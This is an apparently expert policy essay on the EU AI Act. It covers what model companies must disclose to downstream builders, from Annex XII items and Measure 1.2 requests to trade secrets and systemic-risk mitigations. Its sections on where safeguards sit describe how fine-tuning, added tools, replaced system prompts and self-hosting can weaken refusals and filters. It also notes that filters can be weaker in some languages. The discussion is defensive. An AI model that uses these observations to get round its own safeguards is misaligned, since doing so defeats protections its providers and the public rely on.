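A company that builds on someone else's model has a right to documentation written for its own use, in addition to the system cards that anyone can read. Article 53(1)(b) grants this right whether or not the model carries systemic risk, unless the open-source exemption applies. The right belongs to any AI system provider that intends to integrate the model, so the dental software firm can ask for the documents while it is still comparing models, before it signs a contract. The dental practice that buys the finished assistant does not have this right, because it is a deployer.

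### The two tests in Article 53(1)(b)

The documentation must give the downstream provider a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII. In the text that the European Commission reproduces, "and" joins these two requirements, so the documentation must meet both. A model provider breaches the article if it supplies every item in the Annex but does not disclose a serious weakness, or if it describes the model's strengths and weaknesses frankly but leaves out the licence.

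Whether the documentation gives a downstream provider enough understanding of the model depends on what that provider is building. For example, a firm whose product books dental appointments needs to know how well the model handles dates, while a firm that ranks job applicants needs to know whether the model treats equivalent CVs alike.

Only duties under the AI Act itself count. Recital 101, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers more broadly to obligations under "this or other regulations", but a recital can only help interpret an article, not extend it. The dental firm can therefore base a request on its duty to make sure patients know they are writing to a machine. A request based only on data protection law is weaker, though it may still succeed if the information requested also concerns a limitation of the model, such as a tendency to repeat personal details from the training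 data.

### What Annex XII lists

According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, the documentation must start with a general description of the model. This covers the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, how the model is distributed and the licence. It also includes the architecture, the number of parameters, and the types of input and output, such as text or images. Where relevant, the model provider must explain how the model works with outside hardware and software, and which software versions it needs. The dental firm would learn from this whether the model can operate a booking calendar.

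The rest of the Annex requires the model company to describe the instructions, tools and infrastructure that a builder needs to integrate the model, and the maximum size of inputs and outputs. The input limit matters to the dental firm because a patient's messages over several years may not fit into one request. The company must also describe the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, its origin and how the company cleaned and filtered it.

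Providers of high-risk systems can reuse some of this information in their own documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires them to document how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems, and which software versions it relies on. If the dental firm goes ahead with its tool for ranking job applicants, it can take part of that description from the model company's documents.

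The Act requires model companies to make sure their customers understand a model's limitations, but Annex XII, the minimum list of what customers must receive, does not mention limitations or evaluation results. For models with systemic risk only, Section 2 of Annex XI, the list for regulators, requires a detailed description of the evaluations, their results and the method for identifying limitations (Future of Life Institute, *Annex XI*).

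### What the Form gives to each audience

The table shows who gets the main items in the *Model Documentation Form*. The figures are for the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, trained on 15 trillion tokens with 16,000 chips.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, release dates, any model it is based on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
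| General architecture; types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | 4.0 × 10¹¹ | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy; intended uses; suitable kinds of system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Means of integration; required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Licence | Link or statement that none exists | Link or statement that none exists | Type of licence |
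| Type and origin of the data; how the company processed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Languages, subjects and regions in the data; checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of training data | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens | 2 × 10¹³ tokens | No |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ operations | No |
| Training time | About 50 days, or 8 × 10⁵ chip-days | 1 to 3 months | No |
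| Energy used in training; compute for a sample task | Yes | Yes | No |

The recommended lengths for the descriptive items in the downstream column add up to only about 1,100 words, and many of the other items are names, dates and checkboxes.

Most of the omissions make sense. The dental firm doesn't need the number of chip-days, which a competitor might find useful. The omissions in the row on languages and bias are harder to justify. A firm that wants to sell its assistant in Poland would like to know whether the model was trained on much Polish text. A firm building a recruitment tool will have its own duties on bias once the high-risk rules apply, but only authorities receive the model company's account of how it looked for bias in the training data.

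The Form also gives downstream providers less than the Act literally requires on one point. Annex XII requires "the architecture and number of parameters", but the Form gives them only a range for the number, such as 100 to 500 billion. This is probably a reasonable compromise between the Annex and the protection of trade secrets, and the AI Office is unlikely to object, since the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate.

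The parameter range is precise enough for most builders, but not for a company that plans to modify the model heavily and needs the original training compute to work out whether it will become a provider itself. Even if that company correctly guessed that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D (compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens) would give anything from 9 × 10²⁴ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a range that spans the systemic-risk threshold. It would have to ask the model company, which could confirm that the planned training stays below a third of the original compute without disclosing the original figure.

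### The missing field

The Form's most serious gap is that it has no field for evaluation results, known limitations or mitigations. The dental firm could learn from a perfectly completed copy how to connect the model to its software and how much text the model accepts, but not that the model sometimes books "next Friday" for the wrong week.

The fields on intended uses and suitable systems come closest. A company could use them to warn that its model should not give medical advice. But it can also fill them in by describing only what the model is for, which a marketing department will usually prefer.

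*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, March 2025) had additional fields for models with systemic risk. They covered evaluation results and the method for finding limitations, adversarial testing, and model adaptations. These fields followed Section 2 of Annex XI, which concerns documentation for authorities, so the drafters probably never meant them for downstream providers. The final Code moved the subject to the Safety and Security Chapter, where the Model Report covers it.

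Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider's technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation. Since the move, however, the Form does not ask for these results, even in the part for the AI Office. The provider of a model without systemic risk, such as the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, could therefore complete the Form without including any test results.

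One argument for leaving the field out is that a general-purpose model has so many uses that its provider cannot know which weaknesses matter to which customer. If the field were compulsory, providers might fill it with benchmark scores that do not help a dental firm, or with a sentence saying that the model can make mistakes. Firms can also test the model on their own tasks, and should do so in any case.

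This seems to me the weaker side of the argument, mostly because a firm cannot test for a weakness it has never thought of.

The model company has usually run hundreds of tests already, and each customer would waste time rediscovering the same failures. A short field for known limitations, with a link to the main test results, would take little work to fill in. The Commission could add one to the legal minimum without a new law, because Article 53(6) lets it amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops.

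### How Measure 1.2 works

Until then, a downstream provider has to ask for this information. Measure 1.2 of Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* sets out the procedure. A signatory must publish contact details and provide the latest version of the Form's downstream items. It must also answer requests for any further information the downstream provider needs to comply with the Act and to have a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations relevant to its system.

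The signatory has to answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request "save for exceptional circumstances". A question that an engineer can answer from memory should take less than 14 days. The Chapter does not define exceptional circumstances, which might include a sudden security incident but should not include a busy legal department. The exception allows only a delay, so the signatory must still answer afterwards.

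The March 2025 draft had no fixed deadline, and signatories only had to act "in a timely manner". But it committed them to provide the additional necessary information and did not mention a request. The final version sets a deadline, but downstream providers have to work out what to ask for.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that model companies must supply the standard items proactively, so the deadline applies only to these additional requests. Large companies use contact forms. On Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, which cites Measure 1.2, visitors select their role. OpenAI handles requests for model documentation and copyright complaints through the same page, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. On its help page, OpenAI promises to acknowledge and review submissions but does not mention a deadline.

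A request form is a small formality if it releases the standard items immediately. But a two-week wait is hard to reconcile with "proactively", especially for a firm that wants to compare several models before choosing one.

Measure 1.2 binds only signatories of the Transparency Chapter. Meta and xAI have not signed it, so firms building on their models have the rights in Article 53(1)(b) but no promise of an answer within 14 days.

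### A sound request and a poor one

Suppose the dental firm plans to launch its assistant in Poland. It could write:

> We are a downstream provider under the AI Act and plan to build version 2.1 of your model into an assistant that answers dental patients' messages in Polish and books appointments. We have the standard documentation. Under Measure 1.2 of the Transparency Chapter, we also request four pieces of information. The first is your results on how accurately this version interprets dates and times in Polish, because an error would book the wrong appointment. The second is the input length at which accuracy starts to fall, because some patients' message histories are very long. The third is how often the model denies being a machine when its instructions give it a human name, because we must make sure that patients know they are writing to a machine. The fourth is roughly how much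 of the training data is in Polish. If this is confidential, a list of the languages you tested would be enough. We do not need test questions or training data. If you have not tested one of these points, please tell us. We will keep your answers confidential except where the law requires disclosure.

The same firm could also write:

> Please send us all technical documentation for your models, including training data, test results and safety measures. Please also confirm that the models comply with the AI Act and the GDPR and are safe for use in healthcare. This is urgent.

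The model company could answer the second message with a link to its website, and the firm would struggle to show that this broke the Code. The firm did not name a model or describe a product, so nobody can tell which information is necessary. It asked for training data, which customers are not entitled to under the Act. It also asked for a legal opinion on its own compliance and a promise of safety that no company could honestly make.

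The first message links each question to a known model, a specific product and a reason. The third question is the strongest legally because it concerns a duty that already applies to the firm. The fourth is about information that the Form reserves for authorities, but it includes a less sensitive alternative, so a flat refusal would look unreasonable.

It also helps to invite the answer "we have not tested this", because Measure 1.2 commits signatories to provide information but does not expressly oblige them to run new tests. If the provider has never tested Polish dates, the downstream firm then knows that it has to do so itself. Questions about safeguards follow the same pattern but need more care, since some answers could help an attacker.

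### What a provider may refuse

A signatory may decline to provide information that is not necessary for the firm's understanding or compliance, or that is unrelated to the system the firm is building. It may also refuse requests from people who are not downstream providers, such as journalists and rival model developers with no plan to integrate the model. It may not refuse merely because the Form has no field for the information, since Measure 1.2 also covers information outside the Form.

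Trade secrets are the most likely ground for a dispute. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, derive a two-step test from Articles 53 and 78. The information must first qualify as a trade secret under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which means it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If it does qualify, the Directive still allows disclosure that EU law requires or that protects a legitimate interest.

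Few answers to the dental firm's questions would pass the first step. Any customer can measure how often the model misreads a Polish date by sending it a few hundred messages, so that rate is hardly a secret. The exact mix of languages in the training data is more likely to pass, and a company's rules for selecting its data are more likely still. Margoni and King suggest that these rules, the "recipe", are more likely to qualify than the datasets themselves.

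The second step is less certain for downstream documentation. Margoni and King mainly discuss the public training content summary, and Article 53(1)(b) has its own clause protecting trade secrets, which suggests that providers may keep more secret. But if that clause let a company withhold any item it regards as confidential, Annex XII would no longer set a minimum. It is better to first reduce an item's precision, as the Form does with the number of parameters, and remove the item only if that is not enough.

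Companies have an incentive to claim secrecy for too much information. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that treating a system's basic functions as proprietary can obstruct the transparency duties for high-risk systems. In other contexts, national courts have routinely rejected labels as broad as "all company information", according to a survey of trade secret cases cited by Margoni and King. They also rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, where the Court of Justice held that a company could not use a blanket claim of secrecy to defeat a person's right of access under data protection law, and that an authority or court had to weigh the interests in each case.

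Margoni and King would apply the same approach to the AI Act, with the burden of proof on the model company. The analogy is weaker for a software firm than for an individual refused credit, because the firm's interest is largely commercial. Still, disputed claims need an independent reviewer. Measure 1.2 does not provide one, so a firm that receives an unjustified refusal has to take it to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

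It is also unclear how far the Act requires the firm to keep what it receives confidential. Article 53(7) applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to any information obtained under Article 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page shows that those rules apply mainly to authorities, which may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. The rules also cover anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation", which may or may not include a dental software firm.

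The Code does not resolve the question. In their introductory note, Oliver and Bommasani write that all recipients of information in the Form must respect its confidentiality. The Form's confidentiality notice named downstream providers in the March 2025 draft, but the final version names only the AI Office and national authorities. A model company that wants certainty will ask for a confidentiality agreement before it sends anything sensitive. That is reasonable as long as the agreement lets the downstream firm disclose what its own duties require, for example to a regulator.

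### Public web pages and contracts

The Act requires model companies to "make available" the documentation but does not specify how. A company can put it on a public web page, send it to customers under contract, or do some of each.

A web page suits the standard items best. Firms can read it before they choose a model, and small firms see the same text as large ones. For a model whose weights anyone can download, it may be the only practical way to reach downstream providers, because the model's provider does not know who they are. Publication also reveals little confidential information, since the Form already leaves out the exact figures.

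A model provider can change its web page at any time, so a firm that relies on the page should save a dated copy with the model's version number. The firm can then show later what it knew when it designed its product.

A contract allows more detail, because the model company can attach conditions to sensitive information. The contract can also specify the model version, require notice of changes and give the firm a claim for damages if the documentation is wrong. A large customer can negotiate such terms, but the dental firm will probably have to accept the standard ones.

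Those standard terms should not be able to remove the duty. Margoni and King note that companies usually disclose information to downstream providers through contracts, but that the obligation comes from the Act. A clause under which the customer accepts the model "as is" may limit the damages the customer can recover, but the model company still owes it the documentation.

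## Telling downstream providers about systemic-risk mitigations

Suppose a firm wants to sell research laboratories an assistant that reads published protocols, plans experiments and orders reagents. It builds the assistant on one of the most capable models, whose provider has assessed whether the model could help someone produce a biological weapon and has added safeguards. The firm needs to know which safeguards will still work inside its product and which will hinder customers who study viruses.

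No provision of the Act or the Code lists what a model company must tell such a firm about its mitigations, and the Code's Form has no field for them. The closest requirement is in Annex XII, which, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a description of the technical means needed for integration, such as tools and instructions for use. A safety filter that every customer has to install would fit that item, but one that runs on the model company's servers would not, because a customer can connect to the model without knowing about it. The firm therefore has to base its claim on more general rules.

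### How far the general rules reach

Article 53(1)(b) is the firm's strongest basis for asking about mitigations, because it entitles builders to a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and many mitigations affect one or the other. If the model company trains the model to decline questions about growing dangerous pathogens, the firm will experience that training as a limitation. If a filter on the company's servers blocks those questions instead, the model can still answer them when run without the filter. A firm that cannot tell which of these it is buying does not understand the model well, especially if it might later run the model on its own machines. Recital 101, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports this reading, since it gives the integration of models into products as one reason builders need to understand them.

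This argument supports telling the downstream firm what a mitigation does to the model's behaviour and when it stops working. It does not support disclosing measures against theft of the model, or who at the model provider approves a launch, because neither changes what the firm's customers will see. It also does not entitle the firm to learn how a filter works if knowing the filter's effects is enough.

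The article is also meant to enable builders to meet their own duties under the Act, but a firm building a laboratory assistant has few such duties. One possible exception is EU market surveillance law. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that this law applies to all AI systems. It requires their providers to inform the authorities if they have reason to believe that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm can hardly recognise such a risk without knowing what the safeguards were supposed to stop.

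In one recital of the Safety and Security Chapter (Samwald et al.), signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with downstream providers on systemic risk, and accept that this "may involve" agreements to share information. The chapter has no measure that commits signatories to offer such an agreement, so a company that never offers one does not break a commitment. The recital can still be cited against a company that treats its safety work as a matter for the regulator alone.

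Measure 5.1 goes further when a signatory relies on builders to run a filter and counts that filter when it concludes that the risk is acceptable. The signatory then has to tell builders about the filter, because a filter they don't know about can't meet the measure's requirements that mitigations withstand deliberate attack and suit the way the company distributes the model. The measure's examples of safety mitigations include offering tools that other actors can use to reduce the risk, but signatories are free to choose other mitigations.

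Only Measure 9.1 expressly commits signatories to telling downstream providers something. Signatories must inform them of any direct channels for reporting serious incidents, so that downstream providers can report to the signatory or the authorities. The measure does not commit a signatory to warning one downstream provider about an incident in another's product.

These commitments bind only companies that have signed the Chapter, which include xAI but not Meta.

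### Article 25 and high-risk systems

Article 25 has the Act's plainest language on what one company must tell another about a product's weaknesses, but it concerns high-risk AI systems. Its second paragraph applies, among other cases, when a company gives someone else's AI system a new, high-risk purpose, such as using an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate with the new provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, since the July 2026 amendments this includes telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it targeted access for testing.

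The laboratory firm would like that information, but the paragraph covers AI systems, not models. An original provider can also opt out by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The line between a system and a model is not always obvious. Schnurr describes intermediate products that wrap a model in an interface and guardrails, and a hosted service that adds filters and a search tool to a model may count as a system.

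The fourth paragraph does cover models. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* page shows that the legislators had in mind suppliers who contribute to anything from training and testing a model to integrating it into software.

Schnurr suggests what such an agreement might contain for each legal duty. For the duty to manage risks, the supplier could say which types of risk it has found, which mitigations it has applied and how widely it has tested. For the duties on accuracy and security, it could describe events that make the model perform worse, known vulnerabilities and the safeguards against them. For incident reporting, it could tell the builder about serious incidents in other products that use the same model. Schnurr offers these lists as a basis for discussion, but they cover much more of what a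 builder needs to know about mitigations than Annex XII does.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to provide this information to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider about the system in question. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct shows that they knew of such a use and accepted it. The paper appeared in June 2026, before the amendments, in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to.

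The July amendments make the opt-out harder to defend. Legislators revised both the second and fourth paragraphs, but the new text has an opt-out only in the second. The restriction to direct contracts is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a firm that rents a model through a cloud service may have no dealings with the company that made it. Schnurr would let information pass from the model's maker to the cloud service and then to the builder, though Article 25(4) does not mention the first step. Article 53(1)(b) avoids the problem, because the laboratory firm can write directly to the model's maker even if it pays someone else.

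Article 25(5) expressly protects trade secrets under the second and third paragraphs but does not mention the fourth. Schnurr relies on Recital 88 for the principle that suppliers need not compromise their trade secrets, and proposes that they hand over at least the information that is relevant for compliance and that the builder "cannot reasonably obtain by its own means". This is also a good test for information about mitigations. A builder can measure how often the model refuses its customers' questions, but it cannot find out alone which filters the model company assumed would be running.

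The larger difficulty is that the systems the Act calls high-risk are mostly not the ones where systemic-risk mitigations matter most. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields whose high-risk rules will apply from December 2027. A laboratory assistant is in none of these, unless it becomes part of a regulated product such as a diagnostic device. Its maker will otherwise have no right to a written agreement covering risks and mitigations, while a maker of recruitment software, whose customers have little reason to ask about pathogens, will have that right.

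The Commission could narrow this gap without new legislation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that, in June 2026, the AI Office was developing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. Those guidelines concern high-risk systems, but the Office could use the same list of facts to explain what "good understanding" means in Article 53.

### Where a mitigation sits

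A builder needs to know about a model's mitigations because most of them depend on how the builder uses the model. Signatories accept in the Chapter's recitals that a model's risk depends partly on the surrounding system, including other software and the computing power available when the model runs, because these can affect how well mitigations work.

Some mitigations are in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Others run on the provider's servers and check requests sent through the developer interface, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. Others exist only in the provider's own app, such as ChatGPT. The builder is responsible for the rest, even if nobody has told the builder so. The table outlines how four common changes may affect each group. The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a product sends to the model before the user's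 first message.

| | In the weights | In the provider's developer interface | In the provider's own app | Left to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Removing dangerous material from the training data; training the model to refuse | Filters on requests and answers; monitoring; access for vetted customers only | The provider's system prompt; warnings; limits on tools | Checking who the users are; human approval of risky actions |
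| Fine-tuning | May weaken refusals, even if the new training examples are harmless | Filters may keep running, but may work less well on a model that writes differently | A copied system prompt may steer the changed model less reliably | The builder needs to repeat its tests |
| New tools | A search tool may bring back knowledge that the provider removed; refusals learned in conversation may not carry over to actions | Filters may not see what a tool does elsewhere | The app's limits do not cover the builder's tools | Each tool needs its own limits |
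| Changed system prompt | May make refusals more or less likely | Usually little effect | The builder's prompt replaces the provider's, with any safety instructions in it | Instructions alone are a weak control |
| Self-hosting | Stays at first, but anyone holding the weights can try to train it away | Gone | Gone | Grows to include filtering, monitoring and updates |

The law barely covers fine-tuning. If the laboratory firm fine-tuned the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on 50 million tokens of protocols, it would use 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. That is one hundred-thousandth of the amount at which the Commission would normally regard the firm as the provider of a new model. Yet even a small amount of training may weaken the model's refusals. The firm could then be selling a less safe model than the one its supplier assessed, possibly without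 knowing it, and would have no duty of its own to assess the model again.

A dispute over AI answers about elections shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which safeguards are active. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a study of seven AI platforms before the American midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Claude gave such an answer one time in three. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, November 2026). The testers replied that they had got comparable results on the web.

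If the testers are right, the interface does not explain Claude's errors. Gardner reports error rates by platform but not by interface, so this cannot be checked from the published summary. The case is only an analogy, because these safeguards concerned election answers and Anthropic may treat its protections against weapons and cyberattacks quite differently. But a company that built a voter-information service on Claude would have had the same question as the testers, and being told that safeguards "may have been inactive" would not have helped it much. It would have needed a list of the safeguards that come with developer access and the ones it had to supply.

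Few people seem to have studied how often builders receive such a list. Schnurr reports that downstream companies are already asking their suppliers for clarification related to the high-risk rules, but gives no figures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts what model companies publish, so it leaves out what they disclose under contract, which may be much more for a large customer and nothing further for a small one. The AI Office could learn a lot by asking a few hundred builders which safeguards they believe are active in their products and checking their answers with the model companies.

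### What to tell a builder

A model company could put the necessary facts on a page or two. Most of them should already be in its Model Report, so the company would mainly need to choose which to include.

The page for downstream providers should begin by listing the mitigations and where each one is implemented. Model providers often offer several versions of a model with different mitigations, so a downstream provider needs the details for the version it is buying, including any differences between the developer interface and the model provider's own app.

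A downstream provider also needs to know what conditions the model provider assumed when it judged the risk acceptable. The AI Office finds these conditions in the Model Report, but the downstream provider is usually the first to know that its product breaks one of them. For example, if the model provider assumed that the model would never control laboratory equipment and a firm connects it to a robot arm, only that firm knows that the assumption no longer holds.

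Telling downstream providers about mitigations also helps the model company. A signatory must update its Model Report if the model's use or integration into systems changes materially and this undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. It must also keep a description of how the model fits into AI systems, as far as it is aware. Builders who know what the company assumed can tell it when those assumptions are no longer true.

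The page should next describe the safeguards' known limits, including harmful requests they miss and legitimate ones they block. Laboratory customers will soon notice if the safeguards block legitimate biomedical work. In another of the Chapter's recitals, signatories recognise that they should develop methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities.

The page should then state which safeguards the builder must add and which it must not switch off. A model company can make these instructions binding by putting them in its acceptable use policy, which Annex XII already requires it to provide. Vague instructions such as "implement appropriate safeguards" should not count, because they move responsibility to the builder without telling it what to do.

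Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted ("push") from information that a builder requests ("pull"). Requests work well for questions about a particular product, but a builder cannot ask about a change it has not heard of, so the model company needs to send that information unprompted. Article 53(1)(b) obliges the company to keep its documentation up to date but does not expressly oblige it to tell anyone that the documentation has changed. A company could therefore remove a filter and correct its web page the same day without telling any customers. The company should promise on that page to notify customers of changes, and specify how far in advance it will do so.

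Last, the builder needs a contact for incidents. Measure 9.1 covers reports from the builder to the model company, but the company should also state on the page how it will warn builders. If one customer finds that a combination of tools defeats a safeguard, others using the same combination need to know.

### A laboratory assistant built in two ways

The laboratory firm could send its customers' questions to a hosted model or download a model's weights and run them itself. In this example, both models carry systemic risk, so the open-source exemption does not apply and both providers must give documentation to companies that build on the models. The entries in this table are invented.

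| Item | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigations and where they sit | Refusal training in the weights. Filters for biological and cyber risks on the provider's servers, active for every request, including those to fine-tuned versions. Warnings in the provider's app are not part of developer access. | Dangerous biology removed from the training data; refusal training. Both are in the weights. The provider offers a separate filter for download, which is not active until the builder installs it. |
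| Conditions assumed in the risk assessment | All requests pass through the provider's servers. The model can search the web and prepare orders, but does not operate laboratory equipment. | Anyone may remove the refusals. The assessment therefore covers the model without them, with web search but without specialised biological design software. |
| Known limits | The biology filter wrongly stops about 2% of ordinary molecular biology requests, and more in virology. The provider has tested it mainly in English. | Fine-tuning on harmless protocols weakened refusals in the provider's tests. Web search can bring back some of the removed knowledge. |
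| What the builder must add or leave on | Leave the filters on. Check that customers are genuine laboratories. Have a person approve every order. | Install the filter or an equivalent. Test again after fine-tuning. Keep logs. Check customers and have a person approve every order. |
| Notice of changes | An email 30 days before a planned change to a filter; for urgent fixes, an email on the same day. | The downloaded copy does not change by itself. The builder has to subscribe to notices and install updates. |
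| Incident contacts | A staffed address for reports. The provider warns affected customers about incidents elsewhere. | The same address for reports. The provider posts warnings publicly, because it does not know who has the weights. |

With the hosted model, the firm's main task is to avoid interfering with safeguards that someone else operates. It should also pay close attention to the 2% rate of wrong refusals, because planning one experiment might take 30 requests as the assistant looks up a method, checks the stock and revises the plan. If the filter had an independent 2% chance of wrongly stopping each request, at least one would fail in 45% of plans (1 − 0.98³⁰). Wrong refusals probably cluster by subject, so a plant laboratory might hardly ever see one, while a virology laboratory might find the assistant useless. The firm should therefore ask for the rate in its customers' fields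 before it signs a contract.

A model company can address this problem by offering vetted customers a version with fewer filters. Measure 5.1 lists access for vetted users among its examples, and Anthropic already sells one model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. A firm that moves to the less restricted version becomes responsible for some of the safeguards. It needs to know which ones, because the model company may have judged the arrangement safe by assuming that the firm checks every laboratory it serves.

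When the firm downloads the weights, it runs nearly all the safeguards outside the model itself. Its logs are the only record of what happened, and nobody else will notice if the filter crashes. The Act does not require the firm to install the filter if the assistant is not a high-risk system, though the model's licence or use policy might.

Another difference, shown in the second row of the table, is that a company that releases weights cannot count on builders to run its filter, since somebody who wants to misuse the model will leave it out. Samwald and colleagues list vulnerability to the removal of guardrails among the sources of systemic risk, and the Chapter's glossary extends risk assessment to versions with few or no mitigations. The company therefore has to justify the release even if the model's refusals have been removed. The downloadable filter is still worth having because it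 can stop a customer from misusing the firm's assistant, but it does not make releasing the weights any safer.

The firm's own changes can invalidate the assumptions in either version. Connecting the assistant to a machine that carries out experiments goes beyond what the hosted model's maker assessed, and adding protein-design software goes beyond what the downloadable model's maker assessed. The firm should report such a plan to the model company before launch and ask whether the assessment still holds. It can expect an answer about the hosted model, because they have a contract and the provider can suspend access, but if it uses the downloaded model it may have to do the assessment itself.

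### Does the detail help attackers?

A hostile reader would learn from a page like this that fine-tuning weakens refusals, that the filter works best in English, and that the app has protections that developer access lacks. Schnurr warns that malicious actors could exploit information about robustness and security. Confidentiality is also hard to maintain with thousands of customers. Anyone can claim to be a builder, because Article 53(1)(b) covers companies that only intend to integrate the model.

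The usual reply is to tell different readers different amounts. Schnurr proposes three levels for high-risk systems: public information, information exchanged between two companies under a confidentiality agreement, and information that only an authority or a trusted third party sees. They could work like this for systemic-risk mitigations:

| Who sees it | Facts about mitigations |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Types of mitigation and where each sits; the assumed conditions in outline; kinds of change that may weaken a safeguard; what builders must add; incident contacts |
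| Builders whose identity the provider has checked, under a confidentiality agreement | Rates of wrong refusals by subject; test results after fine-tuning; languages and tools with weaker protection; advance notice of changes |
| The AI Office or an independent reviewer | Working ways round a safeguard; the settings of filters; the prompts that testers used |

Information at the public level is of little use to attackers. An attacker with an ordinary account can find out in minutes whether the developer interface is stricter than the app, while an honest builder may never think to check. Overall success rates also seem safe to share, since OpenAI has published the share of cyber jailbreaks that GPT-6 Astra refused.

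Weaknesses are harder to disclose. Saying that a filter is less reliable in Hungarian would save an attacker some time, but a firm selling to laboratories in Budapest needs that information more than almost anything else in the document. Requiring a confidentiality agreement and checking the firm's identity seems a reasonable compromise, though it will not stop a determined impostor. If the weakness is too serious to disclose even to customers bound by confidentiality, the provider should probably not sell access in Hungarian until it has fixed the problem.

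The most restricted level cannot replace the other two. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for sending information to an authority instead of to the builder. The same seems true of Article 53(1)(b), which requires that builders themselves understand the model. An independent reviewer can confirm to customers that a filter works as described without showing them its settings, but builders must still receive, in some form, any information they have to act on.

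For downloadable models, the middle level is mostly unavailable, because the provider cannot ask unknown builders to sign an agreement. Secrecy would also protect less, because an attacker who has the weights can test every refusal in private for as long as necessary.

A more ordinary objection is the burden on suppliers. Schnurr fears that they could receive so many broad requests that legitimate ones are delayed, and suggests letting suppliers ask a builder to justify a request. A standard public page would answer most questions in advance. It would also help small firms, which lack the lawyers to negotiate a confidentiality agreement and the staff to find the weaknesses themselves.

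When a provider discovers a new way to bypass a safeguard, it may need to keep the details secret until it has a fix. In the meantime, it can still tell companies that build on the model what to do, such as disabling a certain tool or requiring a person to approve its use. It can explain why once they have installed the fix.

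## Keeping the documents consistent and current

Soon after a model company writes its public summary and its documentation for builders, it will change the model they describe. Other parts of the Act require the Commission, builders and deployers to disclose information about the same model or the products built on it. When two of these documents conflict, a reader often cannot tell which one is out of date.

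### The other disclosures

| Disclosure | Who writes it, and for whom | What the reader learns | Facts it should share with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Signatory, for everyone | How dangerous the model is and what the company has done about it | Model name and versions; capabilities; mitigations |
| Downstream documentation | Model company, for builders | How to integrate the model, and what it does well and badly | Name and versions; release date; types of input and output; origin of the data |
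| Training content summary | Model company, for everyone | Where the training data came from | Name and versions; release date; types of data and their origin |
| List of models with systemic risk (Article 52) | Commission, for everyone | Which models are subject to the stricter duties | Model name |
| Instructions for high-risk systems (Article 13) | Provider of the system, for deployers | What the system is for, how accurate it is, what can go wrong and how people should oversee it | Limitations that the system inherits from the model |
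| Notices and labels (Article 50) | Providers and deployers of AI systems, for the people who meet them | That they are dealing with an AI system, or with content that one made | Whether the model already marks its output |

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list seems to be public yet. In September 2026 the Commission would not even disclose which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. If a signatory has published no public summary, the list could at least help a reader rule out one explanation, that its model carries no systemic risk.

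Once the high-risk rules apply, the dental software firm will have to provide instructions under Article 13 if it builds its tool for ranking job applicants. The instructions must describe the tool's accuracy and known risks to the employers who use it. Some of the tool's errors will come from the model, so a mistake in the model company's documentation can end up in the instructions.

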